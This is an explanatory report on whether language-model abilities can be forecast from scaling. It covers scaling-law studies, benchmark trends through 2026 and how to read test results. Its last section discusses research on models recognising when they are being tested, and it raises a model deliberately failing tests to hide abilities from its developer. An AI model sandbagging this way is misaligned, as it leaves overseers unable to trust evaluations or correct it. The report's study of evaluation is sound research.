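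A developer with only the two smallest models would find the rise even harder to predict. Both score about 25 percent, so the rise could begin at almost any lower loss, or never. Truong and colleagues add that the fitted S-curve depends on the starting values researchers give the fitting program. Two people could therefore get different forecasts from the same data.

### Sampling until the model succeeds

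Researchers can look for the start of the rise by measuring much smaller success rates. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) had each model attempt the same question repeatedly until it succeeded, up to about 100,000 times. If a model needs 50,000 attempts to succeed once, its estimated success rate is 0.002 percent, which would show up as zero on an ordinary test.

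They trained models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one series on computer code and another on a mixture of code and other text. They expected the success rate to follow

success rate = e^(−c / N^α)

where N is the number of parameters. Schaeffer's team had used much the same formula for exact match. Hu and colleagues fitted it to models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and forecast how the largest model would do. They tried one curve for the whole test, then a separate curve for each question, using the loss on the correct answer to help with the hardest ones.

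| Task | Actual success rate (percent) | Forecast from one curve | Forecast from separate curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, trained on code | 5.990 | 6.550 | 5.987 |
| HumanEval, trained on the mixture | 4.279 | 5.191 | 4.402 |
| Questions about dates | 0.346 | 0.377 | 0.352 |
| Naming a film from emoji | 0.261 | 0.238 | 0.311 |

Hu and colleagues emphasize their best result, a prediction that missed the actual value by only 0.05 percent. On the film task, the same method was off by 19 percent. That is still impressive for a task that the model gets right about once in 400 attempts and that people had cited as an example of an ability that appears suddenly.

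However, the predictions covered only a small increase in scale. The largest model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and, because the amount of training text grew in proportion, used about 2.6 times the compute. The method also fails on multiple-choice tests, because lucky guesses hide such small success rates.

Some abilities grew faster than the formula allows. Hu and colleagues tested models on eight tasks that required them to learn an unusual pattern from a few examples. On five, progress sped up as the models got larger. The other three were so hard that the smallest models sometimes failed all 100,000 attempts.

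Hu and colleagues proved that the many steps in a task can't explain the speedup, although many people explain sudden gains that way. If success at each step follows the formula, progress on the whole task is quick at first, while the easy steps improve, and then slows because the hardest step limits it. They suggested instead that a network might contain two methods for the same task and rely on whichever works better.

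An invented example shows why that would ruin a forecast. Each percentage is the chance that the method succeeds.

| Parameters | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.7 | Almost 0 |
| 1 billion | 1.8 | 0.03 |
| 10 billion | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 100 billion | 7.7 | 28 |

Both methods follow the formula exactly. The first three models score as well as they would using method A alone, so a forecaster would expect the largest model to score 7.7 percent. But it would score 28 percent, because method B has overtaken method A.

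Hu and colleagues fitted a two-method curve to their results, and it matched them better than the original formula did. But a curve with more adjustable numbers usually fits better, and each task had only 20 questions. The researchers called their own check superficial and warned that any curve fitted to the early part of an ability's growth might miss a stronger method that becomes dominant later.

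### Fine-tuning a small model to see an ability early

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, studied the hardest case, in which no existing model does better than chance. When they fine-tuned models on a task, scores began to rise in weaker models than they did without fine-tuning. With more fine-tuning examples, the rise began in even weaker models.

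They described each task with a line that is flat and then bends:

score = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B

The score stays at B until the loss falls to E, and then climbs. With n fine-tuning examples, the position of the bend followed

E = k × (log n)^a + C

where k, a and C are numbers fitted to the results. Suppose that a is 1 and that the bend comes at a loss of 2.2 with 5,000 examples and 2.1 with 500. Each tenfold cut in examples then moves the bend down by 0.1. An ordinary prompt might contain five examples, which is two more tenfold cuts, so we would expect the ability to appear without fine-tuning at a loss of 1.9.

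The team tested this with OpenLLaMA, an open family of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They fitted the curve to snapshots of the 3-billion-parameter model and used the larger models to check the forecast. They then removed the best snapshots, a few at a time, to see how early they could have forecast successfully.

| Test | How far ahead the forecast worked (times the compute) |
|---|---|
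| 57-subject exam | 4.3 |
| GSM8K word problems | 3.9 |
| CoLA (is this sentence grammatical?) | 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 |

Snell and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if it was within 0.1 of the true loss at the bend. This is a generous margin for large models. In the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, a model with ten times Chinchilla's compute has a loss only 0.08 lower than Chinchilla's, so an error of 0.1 at that scale would mean an error of more than tenfold in compute. The OpenLLaMA models are smaller, so their loss falls faster as compute increases, and many of the forecasts were much closer than 0.1. But on GSM8K, one forecast failed even though another, made from weaker models, succeeded.

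The team also tried a harder set of programming problems, called APPS. Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters solved only 0.16 percent of them. After fine-tuning Llama 2 models of three sizes, the team predicted that the ability would appear at a loss about 0.15 lower than the 70-billion-parameter model's. They estimated that reaching this loss would take about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check the prediction, because Meta never trained a Llama 2 that large. But the estimate does show that a small difference in loss can correspond to a more than fourfold difference in parameters.

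This approach could warn developers about dangerous abilities before ordinary tests detect them. But a developer would have to collect examples of the dangerous task and train a model on them, which is itself a risk. Fine-tuning may also help less with long tasks that combine many skills. The team doesn't know why the approach works. Fine-tuning might speed up a change that would have happened anyway, or bring out something the model could already do.

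Snell and colleagues predict abilities in models trained with up to four times as much compute, and they compare this with OpenAI's programming forecast, which covered a thousandfold increase. OpenAI could predict across a much larger increase because its small models were already solving the problems.

### Forecasts from other people's models

Most researchers can't afford to train a whole family of models, and many published families have only three to five models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead combined 77 public models from 21 families. Combining families is difficult because one may get much more ability out of the same compute than another, for instance because its training text was better.

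To get around this, Ruan and colleagues compared the models by their scores on eight common tests. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to look for a few combined scores that account for most of the differences between models. Three such scores accounted for about 97 percent of the variation. The main one, roughly an average of all the tests, accounted for nearly 80 percent by itself, and the other two gave more weight to reasoning and programming. Within each model family, the main score rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute.

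They could then fit an S-shaped curve that relates these combined scores, which they call S, to some harder task:

log(score / (1 − score)) = α + β × S

"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" used only models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to forecast several abilities that people had called emergent. With many models on the graph, some of the supposed jumps became smooth S-curves. The paper also used models weaker than GPT-3.5 to forecast how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, meaning a model that carries out a task in many steps. Programming skill mattered most in this forecast.

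But Ruan and colleagues could forecast GPT-4's performance only after it had been trained, because their formula needed its scores on the simpler tests. A developer could estimate such scores before training from the compute it plans to use, but only for a model family that keeps the same recipe, and any error in the estimates would carry over to the forecast for the harder task. The researchers published their curves in advance so that others could check them against later models.

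In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, Kearns (2025) questions whether the combined scores measure abilities. He argues that the main one mostly stands in for model size, and that the statistical method fits the chosen tests too closely. He built a statistical model that treats size and ability as separate and allows for errors in the tests. It was more accurate than the approach of Ruan and colleagues at predicting scores on tests it had not been fitted to. If he is right, a high combined score is evidence that an AI model is large and well trained, but only weak evidence of which skills it has.

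An average of many tests is still easier to forecast than a single test. David Owen of the research organisation Epoch AI reported in 2024 that his forecasts across a tenfold increase in compute were off by an average of about 6 percentage points for a combined score and about 18 points for single tasks. In a combined score, better-than-expected results on some tasks can offset worse-than-expected results on others. Forecasting the combined score helps predict whether the next model will be better overall, but a developer worried about one dangerous ability needs a forecast for that ability.

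### Why single tests are so hard to forecast

Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast, even though each answer is short and has a clear probability. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer and a larger group of researchers traced the difficulty to the probability that a model gives to the wrong options.

Suppose two models each give the correct option a probability of 0.30. The first gives the three wrong options 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, so it answers correctly. The second gives them 0.45, 0.15 and 0.10, so it answers incorrectly. A larger model might raise the correct option to 0.40 and still answer incorrectly if a wrong option also rises to 0.42.

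Besides the probability of the correct answer, we would therefore have to forecast how the probability of each wrong option changes on every question. Scaling laws for the overall loss don't provide this information.

Scores on other kinds of tests can be just as hard to predict. In 2025, Lourie and other researchers re-examined an earlier study of forecasts and found predictable scaling in only a minority of cases. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives the figure as 39 percent of tasks. In the remaining cases, scores might jump, fall as models grew, or show no clear trend. The results also depended on details of the experiment, and a training dataset that had seemed to produce faster improvement could fall behind when researchers measured the loss on a different text.

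The 39 percent figure depends on the tasks, the models and the scoring rules, and a more careful choice of score can make some tasks predictable. But one successful forecast doesn't guarantee that the next task will be as predictable, and researchers may be more likely to publish the forecasts that worked.

### Borrowing from school exams

Truong and colleagues at Stanford and UCLA tried to get more information from each question using item response theory, which examiners use for standardised tests such as the SAT. It gives each test taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty z. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer is σ(θ − z).

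A model's score on easy questions can help us forecast a larger model's score on hard ones. Truong's team found that ability rose linearly with the logarithm of compute. Suppose ability and difficulty are measured on the same scale, and a model with ability 0 has a 50 percent chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 12 percent chance on one of difficulty 2. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 1 to ability, a model trained with 100 times the compute has an 88 percent chance on the easier question and a 50 percent chance on the harder one.

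The team used 6,612 snapshots of models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 25 different mixtures of text. They used the results for five mixtures to work out how hard each question was. For the other 20, they asked only 50 questions per test, choosing each one to suit the ability the model had shown so far. Across ten tests, this comes to 500 questions instead of 37,682, a reduction of nearly 99 percent.

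They wanted to know which mixture would produce the best billion-parameter model, so they counted how often their method ranked a pair of mixtures correctly. It matched the best existing method on three of the ten tests and did better on four. It found no useful trend on the other three, apparently because the questions were similarly hard and so did little to separate strong models from weak ones.

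Stanford HAI's *New Approach to Scaling Laws Could Change How AI Models Are Trained* (2026) says the method could save millions of dollars in training costs. Those savings would have to come from better decisions about what to train, because the method itself reduces the cost of testing, and researchers still have to train the small models. Choosing the better of two mixtures is easier than forecasting a score, since forecasts that are ten points too high for both still rank them correctly.

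The team estimated each model's ability on an easy set of science questions and used it to predict the curve of scores on a harder set. But they knew how difficult the harder questions were because earlier models had already attempted them. If no model has solved any question of a particular kind, this method can't be used to estimate how far beyond today's models those questions are.

### How small can the models be?

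Forecasts would take much less computing power if researchers could use tiny models. Many researchers had given up on models with fewer than about 100 million parameters because their scaling laws seemed unreliable. Lourie, Cho and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, attribute this to poor tuning. Before each training run, researchers choose settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Small models are especially sensitive to these choices.

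The team trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters under many combinations of settings. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations at each size, they couldn't see a scaling law. With 64, it was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Only 8 percent of combinations came close to the best loss for the smallest models, compared with 28 percent at 134 million parameters. Giving every size equally little tuning therefore makes the small models look worse than they should, which distorts the curve.

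With good tuning, the curve stayed accurate up to 268 million parameters. That is eight times the size of the largest model used to fit it, or about 64 times the compute if the training text grows in proportion. Forecasts for still larger models diverged. The team fitted a separate curve to each of several independent samples of training runs, and the curves agreed near the data but gave very different estimates of the floor. Forecasts far enough ahead depend mostly on that uncertain estimate.

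These are forecasts of loss, which is a guide to abilities only while the training data stays the same. With the data fixed, a researcher can use small models to decide which of two network designs is better. Lourie and colleagues say that if the data changes, small experiments have limited power to predict what a large model will do.

### How far ahead can anyone see?

The forecasts are easier to compare if we state how much more compute the target model used than the largest model the forecast was based on.

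| What researchers forecast | Could the smaller models already do it? | Increase in compute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's loss (OpenAI) | Yes, every model predicts text | At least 10,000 times | Very close |
| GPT-4's pass rate on selected programming problems (OpenAI) | Yes, at least occasionally | At least 1,000 times | Close, except on the easiest problems |
| Success rates on three tasks (Hu and colleagues) | Yes, but sometimes very rarely | About 2.6 times | Off by 0.05 to 19 percent of the actual rate |
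| When scores start to rise on four tests (Snell and colleagues) | Only after fine-tuning | 1.9 to 4.3 times | Within 0.1 of the right loss |

OpenAI's forecast across a thousandfold increase in compute reached much further than other forecasts of abilities. It covered one kind of task, on problems that OpenAI had selected because small models could solve them, and the company controlled the whole training process. For an ability that small models don't show at all, the best forecast reached across about a fourfold increase. The two largest GPT-3 models differed nearly fourteenfold in compute, so even with this method, a forecaster who had only the 13-billion-parameter model might not have predicted what the full model could do.

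All of these methods also start from a task somebody has chosen. None can list what the next model will be able to do, so an ability nobody thought to test for will still come as a surprise. A developer can guard against this only by testing for more abilities.

The forecasts give a rough estimate of how much compute or how low a loss an ability needs, provided that the developer keeps the same data and training method. They don't give a date, which also depends on when somebody will use that much compute and whether a better method will make it unnecessary.

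## Have leading models since 2025 improved smoothly or in jumps?

Since late 2024, a score that combines many benchmarks (public tests used to compare AI models) has risen fairly steadily. Over the same period, scores on some individual benchmarks have gone from near zero to almost perfect in about a year or less.

### The combined score

The combined score is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on nearly 40 benchmarks, according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. A score is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores.

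Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the 13 models that each held the record when they came out, and found that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The gains from one record to the next were uneven. OpenAI's o1 beat the previous record by 6 points in December 2024, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 added less than one in June 2026. Many of the gains are too small to distinguish from noise, because the margin of error for a single model is often two or three points either way.

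The line has predicted well so far. Epoch drew it from data it had on 1 September 2026, in which the latest record was from June. Extended to 3 September, the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the line gives 165.3, with a 90 percent range of 162.0 to 170.8. Epoch later put the model at 167.

The combined score jumped once, at the start of this period. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. The record rose from 130.0 to 136.6, a gain that would have taken more than a year at the earlier rate of 6 points a year. Epoch AI sorted the models into reasoning and non-reasoning by hand and drew a separate line for each, so the date of the break partly reflects that choice. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* put the change of pace in April 2024, five months before the first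 reasoning model.

### How a steady index can hide a jump

Epoch AI assumes that the score on each benchmark follows an S-shaped curve as the index rises. In its simplest form, this is

score = σ(a × (index − d))

Here σ is the same S-shaped function that researchers use to forecast scores from the loss. A model whose index is d scores 50 percent, and a sets how steep the curve is. Here are two invented benchmarks that both have d = 160:

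| Index | Score on a steep benchmark, a = 0.5 (percent) | Score on a gentle benchmark, a = 0.1 (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.7 | 27 |
| 155 | 7.6 | 38 |
| 160 | 50 | 50 |
| 165 | 92 | 62 |
| 170 | 99 | 73 |

At 14 points a year, the index rises 5 points in just over four months. On the steep benchmark, the best model's score would go from 8 to 92 percent in less than nine months, even though the index kept rising at its usual rate.

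Averages can hide sudden changes, just as a smooth loss curve can hide skills that a network learns abruptly. If a different two of forty benchmarks went from 0 to 100 percent each month, the average would rise by a steady 5 points a month.

ARC-AGI-3 is a real benchmark on which scores have risen steeply. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so players must work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. The scores below come from the Standard harness of ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test. A harness is the software that manages a model's memory, tools and attempts during a test. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, is from TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

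| Model | Released in 2026 | Epoch's index | ARC-AGI-3 (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | 155.0 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 161.1 | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 161.6 | 30.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 167 | 62.7 |

If we draw Epoch's kind of curve through the first and last of the four models, it has a steepness of 0.48. It predicts 9 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is close, and 11 percent for Claude Opus 5, which is far too low. But the curve would match Opus 5's actual score if the model's index were about 2.6 points higher, which is within Epoch's margin of error. So the results fit steady improvement on a test where scores rise steeply with ability, though four models are too few to rule out a real jump between Sol and Opus 5.

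Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, rose even more. The best model solved about 5 percent of the problems when Epoch launched the set in July 2025, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 percent. Between the two results, Epoch corrected many of the problems and reduced their number from 50 to 43, so the scores come from different versions of the set. The results are also fourteen months apart, so scores could have risen steadily, by about 7 points a month, or in a jump.

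Two recent Anthropic releases show that the combined score can be a poor guide to a single skill. *Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 Capabilities* reports that Anthropic's September 2026 models scored 162.0 on the company's own version of the index, "exactly on the Mythos-era trend line". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2, released two months later, raised the Fable score on one programming benchmark from 56.3 to 69.9 percent. On RoboDojo, in which the model controls a simulated two-armed robot, the score rose from 27.6 to 64.9 percent.

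A large change in a score can also reflect a change in a model's habits rather than its skill. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, found that Astra had a hallucination rate of 51 percent on a knowledge test, compared with 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's accuracy on the same test was only 4 points higher.

How steady the index looks also depends on its units. Epoch intends a gain of 10 points to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but this depends on its assumption about the S-shaped curves. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling in the length of tasks models could do. If that still held, 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every four months, so a straight line in points would become an ever steeper curve when plotted as task length in hours.

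### METR's time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by how long tasks take people. It pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and times them. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50 percent chance of success. It describes how hard the tasks are, and a model may do them much faster than a person.

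*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. The results lie near a straight line on a logarithmic axis. As with the index, this trend is compatible with abrupt changes on single tasks. For example, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

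METR's test can no longer reliably measure the newest models. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only 31 of the test's 228 tasks take people 8 hours or longer, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). If a later model's horizon jumped from 20 hours to 100, METR could hardly distinguish this from a small improvement.

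Estimates of shorter horizons were also shaky. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. Since the task topics were public, a developer could raise its model's score, even unintentionally, by training on similar tasks. A commenter replied that the case for exponential growth also rests on the six earlier years and on similar trends in other data. That is a good defence of the long trend, but it doesn't show whether a particular model was a jump.

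METR's own corrections could matter more. Its estimates of how long people need to complete tasks are noisy, which probably makes the best models' horizons look too long. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for this might shorten them by about 30 percent, with a plausible range from no change to 60 percent. A 30 percent cut is about half a doubling, or two months of progress if horizons double every four months. Because the error is largest for the newest models, it could also make a steady trend look like it is accelerating.

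The time horizons apply mostly to software. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) reports that horizons were similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. It puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about 2 minutes.

### One model, two scores

ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each level of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

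| Reasoning effort | Standard (percent) | Provider Adapter (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

Changing the harness raised the best score by 37 points with no further training. Astra scored higher in OpenAI's preferred harness with reasoning set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The run that scored 99.9 percent cost about 19,000 dollars instead of 26,000.

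Many news reports mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, and TNW admits that it did too. Sol got its score in the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 percent. In July, before Astra came out, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed how much the harness mattered for Sol. The two settings kept the model's reasoning and condensed long conversations. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness, but Sol solved all six levels with these settings.

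The harness can therefore change when an ability seems to appear. Strands Agents, which makes a toolkit for building AI agents, reports in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 percent in its harness, compared with the model's official 30.16 percent. The company is advertising its own product, so the claim needs an independent check. If it is right, a model from July could already do nearly everything that made headlines in September.

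The Standard scores still show a large improvement, since ARC Prize gave every model the same harness. ARC Prize prefers that harness for comparing models and believes a truly general AI should succeed in it. But part of the improvement may come from models getting better at taking notes for themselves, a narrower skill than working out an unfamiliar game.

### Was it scale?

None of the comparisons between leading models isolates scale. Developers of the leading closed models have changed the training text, the length of the reasoning, the harness and reinforcement learning (in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results) all at once. OpenAI, for example, credits Astra to work on pre-training (the initial next-token stage), reinforcement learning and alignment, and doesn't say how much training compute it used.

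The best-documented case counts against a simple link between compute and ability. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 just over five months later. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 probably took less training compute, yet it scored 150.0 on the index, compared with 137.6 for GPT-4.5. Epoch's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* equates this gap with a typical year of progress at the frontier.

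DeepSeek provides a cleaner comparison because it made its reasoning model R1 by further training the base version of its V3 model, mainly with reinforcement learning. V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024, and R1 scored 139.7 in January 2025. The two models have the same number of parameters, so the gain of nearly 7 points came from post-training and the longer reasoning it taught the model, both of which took additional compute.

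Model families that come in several sizes are better evidence about size itself. In September 2024, Alibaba released six versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, a model for programming. Epoch's index gives them these scores:

| Parameters (billions) | Index |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87 |
| 1.5 | 102 |
| 3 | 107 |
| 7 | 113 |
| 14 | 116 |
| 32 | 119 |

Every increase in size raised the combined score, and the gains became smaller. Only the first gain was large, and its size is uncertain because the smallest model's score could be anywhere from 63 to 99. The combined score rose smoothly with size here, although scores on single tests might have jumped.

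Size alone also doesn't seem to explain recent progress. Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 125.5 with 70 billion parameters and 129.0 with 405 billion. At that rate, matching the 14 points by which the record rises each year would take about a thousand times as many parameters, and no developer enlarges its models that much every year. The estimate is crude because each score has a margin of about three points or more, and because the estimate ignores any increase in training text.

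Epoch has tried to separate the effects statistically, using estimates of how much compute went into each model. It concluded that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about six each year. That result depends on the accuracy of the compute estimates. According to a reply in the discussion of the index's launch, compute figures are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones.

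### What forecasters missed

People wrote ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath because they expected models to solve such problems eventually. They had therefore foreseen the abilities behind the high scores, though the scores may have come sooner than many expected.

Expert forecasts have the same kind of error. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) how likely AI was to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts put the chance at 8.6 percent and the superforecasters at 2.3 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025. In 2026, the institute wrote that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

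This record covers only benchmarks, and performance at real work may differ. In November 2026, Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own office (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its index. Someone who was wrong about every benchmark could therefore still be right that AI would be slow to take over whole jobs.

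ARC Prize made a different mistake. Before it launched ARC-AGI-3, it foresaw that models might win the games, but it expected a winning model to need many more moves than a person because it would have to explore more. In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra needed fewer moves than the typical successful player on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize now describes an almost binary pattern, in which a model that has grasped the rules plays about as efficiently as people do.

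Fable 5.2's skill with robots comes closer to an unforeseen ability, since Anthropic reports that it can control robots even in tasks it was never explicitly trained for. But the skill wasn't new, because the previous version already scored 27.6 percent on RoboDojo. Outsiders also can't search the training data for material that might have taught the model this skill.

Forecasts of the index are little help in predicting scores on single tests. Epoch's range for 3 September, from 162.0 to 170.8, was correct and narrow enough to be useful. But on the curve drawn through the ARC-AGI-3 scores above, that range runs from 13 percent to 91 percent, so even a forecaster who knew the curve in advance couldn't have said whether Astra would fail most of the games or win nearly all of them.

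### Does scaling suffice?

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher who used to lead Cohere's research lab, argues in her 2025 essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that training compute has become an unreliable guide to performance. One of her examples is that Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, an older model with more than twenty times as many parameters. Llama 3 8B also scores higher on Epoch's index, at 116.3 compared with 111.7, though the margins of error overlap. By 2026 there was a larger gap in scores between Google's Gemma 4, which has 31 billion parameters and scored 142.4, and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which scored 129.0.

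These comparisons show that better methods can outweigh size, but size still helps. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, which Meta released on the same day as the small one, scored 122.6. A developer with a better method can usually get even better results by using it on a larger model.

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, still held in September 2026 that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. He has long argued that a system can't learn how the physical world works by predicting text. Some of the newest results count against the strongest version of this argument. ARC Prize found that Astra reduced unfamiliar games to compact sets of rules and used them to plan its moves, and Fable 5.2 did better on RoboDojo than most systems built specifically to control robots. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and RoboDojo is a simulation, so neither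 result shows that a model could cope with an ordinary kitchen.

On the other side, the blogger thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes Alex Albert of Anthropic predicting that "robotics will fall to the bitter lesson too". The bitter lesson is the computer scientist Rich Sutton's claim that general methods that use more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on built-in human knowledge. The RoboDojo result is the kind of evidence that would support this claim, since a general model beat specialised ones. But Anthropic hasn't published how much compute the model took or what it trained on, so the result is clearer evidence for general methods than for scale.

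Gary Marcus, who disputed in September that Astra was a general AI, thinks the industry has changed what it means by scaling. Scores on the index partly support this view. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI called its largest model at the time, scored about 8 points more than GPT-4o but 5 points less than o1, released two months earlier. Developers then put much more effort into reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

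Much of the disagreement depends on what "scaling" means. If it means training larger networks on more text, progress since 2024 suggests that it was not enough, because the fastest gains came after developers added something else. The same gains support scaling if the term means using more compute with any method that makes good use of it. But developers first had to find those methods, and scaling laws don't predict when they will find the next one.

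## What can tests of one model tell us about the next?

A developer that can't forecast an ability can still test the models it already has. In August 2026, OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it did smaller-scale training and tests to see how its models behaved, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). This smaller-scale work only helps if OpenAI interprets the results correctly and the large run doesn't produce something the smaller runs gave no sign of.

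### Why a model fails a test

A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability, the test didn't bring the ability out, or the scoring hid it. In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) gave 11 models 400 prompts, half from tests of AI systems and half from ordinary use. The models had to classify each prompt as one or the other, so guessing would score 50 percent.

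Manek also looked for the answer in the thousands of internal numbers that each model's layers pass along. Manek used 203 contrasting pairs of examples to work out how these numbers differ on average between a test and ordinary use. This difference serves as a probe, a simple calculation that gives each new prompt a score. The table reports the probe's result as the chance that it ranks two prompts correctly, one from a test and one from ordinary use, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

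| Model | Usable answers (percent) | Correct among those (percent) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 60 | 50.8 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 100 | 47.5 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100 | 50.7 | 0.59 |

All three models failed, but probably not for the same reason. Manek's program marked answers by looking for words such as "testing" or "deployment", and 40 percent of the Llama model's answers contained none of them. Manek left those answers out. Counting them as wrong would have given a score of about 30 percent, far worse than guessing, mostly because of the form of the answers. A tester can avoid this mistake by counting unusable answers separately and reading some of them. Exact-match marking can similarly hide partly correct answers, which partial credit will reveal.

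The Qwen model answered every time and did no better than guessing, yet its internal numbers separated the two kinds of prompt fairly well. The model therefore had some of the information but didn't use it successfully in its answers. Better prompts, tools or fine-tuning might bring out such hidden ability, which researchers call elicitation. Changing the harness did so for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3. Fine-tuning is a stronger check than a new prompt, but its results are harder to interpret because enough examples may teach the model the task rather than reveal what it could already do.

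The Gemma model is the best candidate for really lacking the ability, since both its answers and its probe result were close to guessing. We still can't be sure. Testers can show that an ability is present, but when they don't find one they can only report how thoroughly they looked. This kind of probe finds only information that the network stores in a simple form, and Manek warns that finding the information doesn't show that the model uses it. Manek also reported the result from each model's best layer, which slightly inflates all the results because some layer will do well by luck.

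A model that can recognise a test might also fail it on purpose, to hide an ability that would lead its developer to hold the model back. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, but lists as a limitation that such abilities might be stronger than the company believes.

### Why a model passes

A high score can mislead too. Kearns describes several causes, including models memorising the answers to test questions they saw during training. Changing the names in an arithmetic problem or rewording a question can also alter scores drastically, which suggests that some models had learned the wording better than the mathematics.

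Manek checked for memorisation in two ways. One check gave each model the first 60 percent of a question and compared its continuation with the real ending, and the two were not close. The other measured whether the models predicted the test's questions better than similar text, and every model predicted them worse. These results make simple memorisation unlikely, but the models could still have been trained on a lot of text about AI testing in general, and the comparison text overlapped with the test.

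Companies can also choose which results to publish. Kearns cites 2025 research that found selective reporting had distorted Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions of a model, and the typical random error in a score is 2 points. The best of the ten scores will be about 3 points too high on average. Retesting the top-scoring version on new questions would remove this advantage.

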